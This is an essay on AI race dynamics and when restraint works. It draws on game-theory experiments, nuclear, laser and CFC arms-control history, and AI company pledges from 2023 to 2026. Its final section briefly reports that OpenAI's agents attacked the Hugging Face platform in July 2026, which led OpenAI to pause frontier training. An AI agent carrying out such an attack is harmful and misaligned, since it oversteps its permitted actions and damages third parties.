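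| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe, so they have no joint reason for restraint. In the other two versions, both players would be far better off if both chose Safe. But a rival can easily beat a player who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. The rival wins by half a step and runs a risk of only about 10%, even in the most dangerous version.

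Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence their choices. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers added the 10% version later, and the figure in that version was 64%. The difference is significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not after controlling for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. In the 10% version, 69% of the players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

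The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns and found that players tended to match each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The odds were also more than twice as high after a round in which both had chosen Unsafe as after one in which both had chosen Safe.

This suggests that one round of mutual Unsafe play leads to another, but some pairs may have been more inclined to it from the start. The preregistered regression accounts for such differences between pairs. In it, the rival's last move has a weaker effect, and players who are level choose Unsafe about as often after a mutually Unsafe round as after a mutually Safe one.

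The finding in the paper's title is also less certain than it sounds. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with the player in front slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The data therefore support a narrower claim, that falling behind may make players more likely to choose Unsafe after both have chosen Safe.

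If both patterns are real, restraint is easier to protect than to restore, because a player who falls behind is the most likely to abandon it, and the rival then tends to follow. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since nobody intervened early or late in a race. Also, as in Han and colleagues' model, the danger falls only on the player who takes the risk, and a player who loses the race escapes it entirely.

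### A threshold nobody can locate

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how groups respond to a shared danger. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap tokens at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every token bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few tokens, a "catastrophe" cost every member about €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged how many tokens they would buy, but neither was binding.

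| What the students knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average tokens bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Groups that knew the threshold succeeded 18 times out of 20, and in each of the two failures a single student had bought far fewer tokens than promised. Of the 20 groups that didn't know it, 16 bought too few tokens to have any chance of success, and the best of the other four still faced an 80% chance of catastrophe.

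The explanation is how much an expensive token is worth to the student who buys it. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and nine of the ten students buy 15 tokens each. If the tenth buys 14, she saves €1 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold, so nobody wants to cut back. Buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because no student can reach the threshold alone, but talking beforehand is usually enough for a group to settle on the better equilibrium.

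If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra token within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also earns the usual €0.05, but the token costs €1. The same token is worth €2 to the group. The students would all gain if they all kept buying, but each gains by stopping, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

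*Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) had derived the same result for treaties between countries. The theory was too pessimistic about students who didn't know the threshold. It implied that they would buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap tokens. However, only 18% to 25% of these students bought at least as many tokens as they had pledged, compared with 98% of students who knew the threshold.

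The theory also implies a limit to how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Cooperation can hold if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost of an expensive token, here 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 tokens. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges narrower and wider than this limit.

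| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups also had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups rather than a replication.

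Better information may therefore have no effect on behaviour until it sufficiently narrows the range in which the threshold could lie, and then change behaviour sharply. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that such information tends to arrive late, when there may be little time to act on it.

A group can also tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the stakes are higher. If the catastrophe cost each student €95 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory hold even when the threshold might be anywhere from 100 to 200. AI developers who counted the full harm of a disaster to everyone might therefore hold back without knowing where the danger begins. Companies that count only their own lost profits, like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would need to know the threshold much more precisely.

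A counter-incentive could get players to buy tokens even when they don't know where the threshold is. When the range of possible thresholds is widest, a token costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to its buyer, so a fine of just over €0.80 for each token not bought would make buying the better choice. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a treaty, which work in a similar way.

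Fudenberg and Koh's firms always know where the safety level is, but real developers don't. These experiments suggest that this uncertainty could do more to prevent restraint than disagreement about how bad a disaster would be. The danger from AI may also rise gradually instead of appearing at a single point, in which case developers would have no obvious line to agree on.

### Overturning a convention

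Unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, AI developers who agreed to pace development would have to give up an established habit. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues studied how a committed minority can change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began to insist on a different one.

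In five of the groups, these insiders made up less than 25% of the members, and the convention survived. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where the insiders made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched to the new name. In one comparison, a single extra insider was enough to change the outcome.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In simulations reported in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), the minority needed to overturn a convention is about 24% if people base their choice on their last 12 encounters, and about 40% if they base it on their last 100. Conventions are therefore harder to overturn when people draw on a longer memory, which is a modest argument for acting early. But if people value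 the new convention twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough.

The naming game result does not show that one of four leading AI companies could make pacing the norm. The insiders kept using the new name regardless of the consequences, while neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to pace first. Also, nobody in the naming game gains by departing from the majority, whereas a company that races while others pace may gain a great deal. The result applies better to professional norms, such as whether researchers expect one another to publish safety tests, because the reward for following those norms comes largely from fitting in.

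Groups can also make change harder than it needs to be. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually shifted people's preferences away from an existing norm, so that each person had to weigh the benefit of leaving it against the cost of standing out. A threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of the groups. When participants could set the cost of standing out themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

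### Early and late help

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) tested directly whether help works better early or late. Participants in groups of four played employees of a firm whose output depended on whoever worked least. Each employee chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Employees lost 5 points for each unit of their own effort and earned a bonus of 6 points for each unit of the group's lowest effort.

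All four employees are better off if they all choose 40 than if they all choose 0, but raising effort is risky. An employee who goes from 0 to 10 loses 50 points if anyone else stays at 0 and gains only 10 if all the others move too. The move is worthwhile only if there is more than an 83% chance that all the others will move. By the tenth round, 45 of the 58 groups had at least one employee choosing zero effort.

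Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the groups, and the lowest effort rose in 33 of them. Raising the bonus to 14 cuts the chance needed from 83% to 36%, yet the largest increase worked no better than the smaller ones. In the researchers' view, a higher bonus served mainly as a signal to move together, since each employee knew that the others had seen it too. When they cut the bonus from 14 to 6 in some groups after ten rounds, effort fell, but not to its old level.

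To test the effect of delay, the researchers introduced the bonus of 14 after ten rounds in 29 groups and after twenty rounds in another ten. Both sets responded equally well at first, but in the late groups, employees who had raised their effort gave up sooner when others didn't follow, and these groups did slightly worse in the end. The difference is significant only under the less cautious of the researchers' two statistical methods.

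This is weak evidence for acting early, and it concerns only one of the reasons delay might matter. The employees in the late groups had become more pessimistic about one another, but they hadn't taken on debts or gained influence over the manager who set the bonus. During a delay, an AI industry could take on debts and gain influence over the people who set its incentives.

Temporary bonuses may not work as well for AI either. Once all four employees are working hard, none of them gains by slacking, so they can keep working hard after the bonus ends. A temporary subsidy for pacing could work the same way in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that expect each other to pace have no reason to race. But in a prisoner's dilemma, firms would go back to racing as soon as the subsidy ended.

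### From players to AI developers

The most obvious objection to applying these results to AI, though not always the most serious, is that the stakes were small. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, cooperation depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of preventing it, so a game played for €15 can have the same structure as one played for billions. The experiments can't show whether people behave differently when the sums are life-changing or when a mistake could kill people.

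The players also answer to nobody, whereas a chief executive who wants to slow down may have to persuade a board, investors and staff, any of whom might prefer someone less cautious. But executives can talk to their rivals, sign agreements and invite inspectors, which the players in the race game couldn't do. The race game may therefore make restraint look harder than it is. The threshold experiments may make it look easier than it is, because the students could talk to each other and had no shareholders.

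Most of the games lasted about an hour or less, which left little time for habits to form. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day experiment in which a higher risk of collective loss led to stronger norms of cooperation, and these norms held up better when the risk later changed. If the same is true of AI developers, norms that form while they take the danger seriously might survive a period when the danger seems lower.

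The race models predicted fairly well how players would respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace only while they see their rivals pacing, and players in the race experiment also tended to match their rivals. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which a state keeps racing while behind, which fits the more tentative finding about players who fall behind.

The models predicted the effect of risk less well. Both Han and colleagues' model and Fudenberg and Koh's imply that a large enough increase in risk should make restraint more common, but in the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. The model in Fernández Domingos and Han's own paper predicted almost no Unsafe play at 90% if people reliably copied whatever earned the most. It matched the data only when people's choices were assumed to be mostly random. Warnings about risk may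 therefore slow a race less than the models imply, at least while each player can see the other moving ahead.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, uncertainty about who would win the race favours a pause, but Barrett and Dannenberg's experimental groups failed because they were uncertain about where the danger begins. AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty, and these experiments don't show which would have the stronger effect.

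All of these experiments also leave out the process that would make incentives lock in. The experimenters set the payoffs for racing and holding back, and the players can't change the rules. A game that let the leaders spend their winnings to weaken the penalties for Unsafe play would test lock-in more directly.

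## Earlier technologies that were restrained early, late or not at all

Outside these experiments, governments have had to decide over decades when to restrain real technologies, while arsenals and industries grew up around them. They tried early to control the atomic bomb and failed, but their early action against blinding lasers succeeded. They acted late on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and that also worked. They had several chances to ban missiles with multiple warheads but never managed to.

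### The Baruch Plan

Some people saw the danger of a nuclear arms race very early. In September 1944, ten months before the first atomic test, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years, and the Soviet Union took five. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces a series of proposals for averting an arms race, beginning with the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the bomb before it was built. After hearing him out, Roosevelt suspected that Bohr was a security risk.

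The most detailed proposal came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Its consultants, led by Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would never be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread those plants among many countries so no country would start far behind if the scheme collapsed.

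President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch's version returned mining to private companies, added swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He presented it to the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that the veto remain.

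Much of the disagreement was over who would go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by opening its uranium resources to a survey, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only their uranium and their technical progress to bargain with, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that the Americans feared they would disarm while the Soviets kept building in secret.

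Both governments also had strong reasons to continue. The United States had shrunk its army and was relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviets lacked both the uranium and the industry to build their own bomb soon. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, calls the UN discussion "a debate in name only". In December the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped them from going further.

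Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. The hardest to remove was a conflict between transparency and security. Stalin believed that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would expose the Soviet Union to attack. Better diplomacy would not have changed that. The world's stock of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

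The case is usually cited as an example of early action that failed. Although the technology was still new, the race was already well under way. One country had a monopoly it expected to keep for years, and the other was ten months into a programme to break it. As in the earlier example of sharing a prize, an agreement is easiest to reach while there is no favourite. Bohr made his proposal before the bomb had been tested, but the Americans were already far ahead.

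Delay then ruled out one form of control but made another possible. In 1946 experts thought uranium ore was rare enough for an international authority to own all of it, but by the 1950s prospectors had found too much for that to work. Meanwhile, satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling gradually made it possible to monitor a rival's nuclear activities from a distance, which eased the dispute over inspectors. Treaties followed, though they were much narrower than Baruch's plan.

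### Missiles with several warheads

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. Of the four cases, this one most closely matches a destabilising incentive, because MIRVs give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

To see why, suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all its missiles destroys about 800 of its rival's and has none left, while the rival has 200. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can send two at each silo using only 667 missiles. It destroys about 960 of the rival's missiles and has 333 left, while the rival has 40.

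Missiles on submarines would survive a first strike, so striking first was never safe. But in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire its land-based missiles before it lost them. A US Department of Defense history estimates that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can each hit a separate target) could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

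*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) follows the American decisions through government records. President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defences and partly because extra warheads were a cheap way to add firepower. By January 1967 State Department experts were proposing a ban on testing new weapons. They and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, expected an American MIRV to push the Soviets into building their own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that nobody could verify a ban without inspectors on the ground. The first test took place on 16 August 1968. Within a week, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks due that autumn did not begin.

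A ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles had to come before the tests were finished. Satellites and radar could probably detect test flights, so each country could check such a ban from outside. But once a missile had passed its tests, only inspectors could tell whether it carried one warhead or several, and the Soviet Union refused to admit any. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests and planned 21 more over the next year.

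That summer Gerard Smith, the director of the US arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. His agency had calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo. Forty-five members of Congress warned that it would be too late to stop MIRVs once testing was complete. President Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviets.

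Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to recover the nuclear superiority that a Soviet build-up was eroding, but under pressure from Congress they offered a ban in April 1970. It covered testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspection. The Soviet counter-offer covered production and deployment but not testing, with no inspection. Each side had exempted the stage that suited it, since the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets had yet to start. Kieninger argues that Kissinger included inspections to make sure Moscow would refuse. The Americans completed their tests that summer, after which a ban on test flights alone would have left the Soviets permanently behind.

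The first American MIRVs went into silos in 1970, although Kieninger puts their deployment a year or two later. SALT I, the arms agreement that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, capped launchers but not warheads. The 1,710 American missiles it allowed could carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet missiles. Smith had warned in 1969 that if negotiators left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

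The American lead soon shrank. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Kissinger now wanted limits but had little to offer in exchange. One of his proposals would have let the United States keep MIRVs on land-based missiles while denying them to the Soviet Union. In private he called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, more than either had yet deployed.

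In early December Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought harder about a "MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) treats this remark as the nearest he came to regret. A later post (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) dismisses it as lacking candour, because everyone involved knew what the consequences would be. If Kissinger was right, this was Collingridge's problem of acting before the harms are clear. The records mostly support his critics. Smith's warnings reached the White House, and the CIA had already found signs of a Soviet programme. Nixon and Kissinger's error was to misjudge how fast the Soviets would catch up. They expected to stay ahead, so more research on the dangers of MIRVs would have made little difference to them.

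Each side's interest in a limit depended on its position in the arms race. The Soviets rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it would have kept them behind. Nixon rejected one when the United States was ahead, and Kissinger came to support limits only as that lead disappeared. The two countries were closest to agreeing terms in 1969 and 1970, when they had roughly equal numbers of launchers and a test ban was still easy to verify. Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal even then.

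Another chance came after the Cold War. START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Moscow by then accepted on-site inspectors, so the obstacle of 1970 was gone. But Russia kept most of its warheads on the missiles the treaty would have abolished, while the United States kept many of its warheads on submarines. Russia's parliament did not approve the treaty until April 2000, and then only on condition that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, stayed in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II.

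By 2014 the United States had chosen on its own to cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, while Russia went on building new ones with several. MIRVs had become harder to ban after a certain point, which people identified at the time, but a ban was still possible. Before that point, it would have required only satellite monitoring and a promise. Afterward, it required inspectors and an expensive rebuilding of Russia's forces, which both governments appeared willing to accept for a few years in the 1990s.

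### Blinding lasers

Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons when Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross began campaigning in the late 1980s against lasers designed to blind people. The technology was nearly ready. The US Army was developing a laser to mount on a rifle, and in 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable one for export. Doctors already knew how lasers damage the retina and could not repair the damage, so the campaigners did not have to forecast the harm.

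The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It cancelled the rifle-mounted system soon afterwards. In October 1995, states adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which took effect in 1998 and has no provision for verification.

The protocol bans only weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, along with their sale or transfer. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs, disable sensors or dazzle people temporarily, even if this sometimes blinds somebody by accident. They therefore kept nearly every use they valued. They also had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier, and a small, cheap blinding weapon would have threatened the troops of rich countries as much as anyone's. A state that broke the ban would have gained little and provoked considerable disgust.

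Timing probably helped, because no army had trained units around these weapons and few companies depended on selling them. But it is hard to say how much, because a weapon with so few advantages might still have been easy to ban ten years later.

### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Manufacturers had been producing chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, since the early 1930s, and by the 1980s they were in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam, spray cans and the solvents used to clean electronics. Industry valued the equipment that depended on them at more than $100 billion in the United States alone. By Collingridge's reasoning, controlling CFCs should have been slow and costly by then.

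In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Producers disputed the evidence. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants were cheap. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for replacements in the 1970s but wound down the search around 1980 because it saw no market for more expensive chemicals.

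In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was vanishing every spring. The following year DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, after a scientific panel had confirmed that ozone was declining over populated regions too, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992.

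DuPont's change of position had several plausible causes, and historians weigh them differently. The evidence had become much stronger. The company also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave European competitors free to keep selling CFCs, so a treaty that bound everyone suited it better than a national law. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell whatever replaced them.

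Substitutes for CFCs did not exist in commercial quantities when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market, and the protocol created that market. A rule can therefore lead companies to develop the substitutes that make it bearable, if someone already has a fair idea of how to make them. This also suggests that the pause in research after 1980 delayed the substitutes by several years.

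The protocol also used counter-incentives to draw countries in. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more costly for the rest. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Verification relies mostly on countries reporting their own figures, but atmospheric measurements provide a check. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

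Acting late on CFCs prolonged the damage. The chemicals stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until the 2060s. But the industry's size didn't make restraint practically impossible, and the largest producer eventually helped solve the problem.

DuPont's example may not transfer easily to AI companies. DuPont had other businesses and could give up CFCs, but a company that only develops frontier models has nothing else to sell. Its position would be closer to DuPont's if it could earn most of the same revenue from existing models, or from a safer kind of system that its rivals also had to use.

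### Comparing the cases

| Attempt | Timing | Substitutes | Verification | Actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Few bombs, but a race under way | None | Needed inspectors, whom Stalin would not accept | Two that mattered | Failed |
| MIRV ban, 1969–1971 | During American testing | More single-warhead missiles, at higher cost | Possible from outside until testing ended | Two | No agreement |
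| START II, 1993 | Over 20 years after deployment | Single-warhead and submarine missiles, costly for Russia | Inspectors accepted | Two | Signed, never in force |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Before wide deployment | Many other weapons | None | Many states, few with programmes | In force |
| CFCs, 1987 | Over 50 years after production began | Expected within about five years | Reported figures and air samples | Few producers, many users | Phased out |

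Timing by itself explains little of this pattern, since early and late attempts each include successes and failures. A small number of actors does not guarantee agreement either. All three nuclear attempts depended on two governments, and each saw the other as its main threat. The CFC talks involved dozens of countries, but none of them expected that giving up CFCs would leave it open to conquest by a rival.

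Verification mattered most where cheating would have brought a large advantage. Nobody insisted on inspections for blinding lasers because a secret stock would have changed very little, but secret atomic bombs in 1950 might have decided a war. If a hidden AI project could give its owner a decisive lead, AI is like the bomb in this respect, and whether chips and data centres can be checked becomes a central question.

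The availability of substitutes matches the outcomes best. Agreement was at least possible where states or companies had another way to get most of what they wanted, or could expect one soon. Similarly, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviews arms control treaties since 1868 and finds no clear case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it.

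Three treaties seem to contradict the claim. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, but nuclear powers already had a better deterrent, and British analysts had judged that germ weapons would add almost nothing to it. The Soviet Union flagrantly violated the convention. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, where few people thought they would be useful, and it restricted deployment but not development. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that would not have worked well enough to change the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences looked more promising.

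The Baruch Plan fits the finding, since nothing could replace the bomb and no agreement followed. The ban on blinding lasers fits because armies had alternatives. CFCs fall outside the finding because they were not weapons, but they show that a substitute does not always have to be ready. MIRVs show that having a substitute isn't enough. Nixon kept them even though the United States could have bought more single-warhead missiles instead, and even though a ban was in prospect on the defences that MIRVs were meant to penetrate.

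In discussing the ABM Treaty, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on knowing how missile defence turned out. In 1969 supporters of the technology took it very seriously. Nixon called the Senate's approval of an American system, by a single vote, a major victory, and the Soviets had already built defences around Moscow. Under the treaty, both governments gave up most of what they might have built. The finding holds mainly because both could still deter an attack by keeping enough missiles to retaliate.

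The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which is on the study's own list of treaties, is a more awkward example. The leading naval powers capped the number and size of their battleships, which most admirals then considered the decisive weapon at sea. They could still build cruisers and submarines, which could be called substitutes, but few admirals would have agreed at the time. Japan withdrew in the 1930s. The terms "powerful" and "substitute" are loose enough to explain away almost any exception, so the finding is best read as a strong tendency.

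This is still discouraging for AI, because there is no obvious substitute for the most capable general-purpose system. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals partly because an extra warhead was worth little to a country that could already retaliate after any attack. If each advance in AI keeps bringing a military advantage, rivals may never reach a similar level at which they are content to stop.

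They offer some support for acting early. They suggest that verifiable limits might be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead, because a leader has more to give up and a government that doesn't know whether it will win has more reason to want protection from losing. The nuclear cases fit this pattern. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, states that are nearly level are the most likely to race. This may be because the model assumes a large prize for whoever comes first, whereas nobody could win the nuclear race outright once both sides were able to retaliate.

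### What so few cases can support

Five attempts involving four technologies can't establish a general rule. Three of the five concern nuclear weapons and the same two rivals, so they are hardly independent. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the history of the Baruch Plan as a single observation, because one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend learning from how people reasoned and negotiated instead of from the result.

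These cases are also famous because of how they ended. No treaty results when a government quietly decides not to develop a weapon, or when a proposal fails in committee. Nobody has a full list of the occasions when states might have restrained a technology, so the share of early attempts that succeeded is unknown.

The most serious problem with comparing these cases is that a technology's value affects both when governments act and whether they succeed. Governments can ban a weapon early when nobody badly wants it, but if they fail to ban a valuable one early, they will still be arguing about it decades later. A simple count of cases would therefore make early action look effective even if timing had no effect. This makes the ban on blinding lasers weak evidence for acting early on AI, since few people would pay much for a blinding laser and a great many are paying for AI.

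The AI race also differs from the nuclear one in ways that make restraint easier in some respects and harder in others. Private companies lead it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that governments can fine companies and take them to court, which they can't do to one another. But AI already earns money in many industries, while the commercial value of atomic energy in 1946 was still mostly a hope. The delegates who heard Baruch speak had also all seen photographs of Hiroshima, and AI has produced nothing comparable to focus today's negotiators on the danger.

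Following one technology over time avoids part of the problem, because the technology to be restrained stays roughly the same. The main evidence on MIRVs was available by 1969. Nixon had it but wanted to win, and each year of delay mostly made a ban harder to verify and gave each side more missiles to protect. The decisive evidence on CFCs arrived in 1985, and it changed the largest producer's interests faster than the industry's growth could entrench them. Waiting helped when it brought information that someone with power was prepared to act on.

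## What AI companies and governments have done, 2023 to 2026

AI developers refused to pause when thousands of people asked them to in 2023, but some paused voluntarily in 2026. If the incentive to race had been hardening, one would expect developers to have become less willing to pause. But the evidence of danger was also much stronger by 2026, as it was for CFCs by 1985, and the pauses were short. How much the companies lost by pausing is better evidence about the incentive than the number of pauses.

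### The pause letter and the early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

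In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) compared the public disclosures of 16 companies with what they had promised and gave them about half the available points on average. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, though they may have had good reasons not to disclose their security arrangements.

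At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself. California has since given some promises of this kind legal force through SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is a tiny deterrent for companies of this size.

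Anthropic had made the most demanding promise. In a policy published in September 2023, it committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

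Kaplan's explanation is consistent with an incentive to race that had hardened, but the pressure may have been just as strong all along. The promise barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from dangerous enough to trigger it. By 2026 the company might soon have had to honour it, and the pressure could have become visible only because the promise was about to limit what the company could do.

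### Amodei's call for pacing

OpenAI was the first large developer to slow down after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of cyberattack skill that OpenAI's own rules class as critical.

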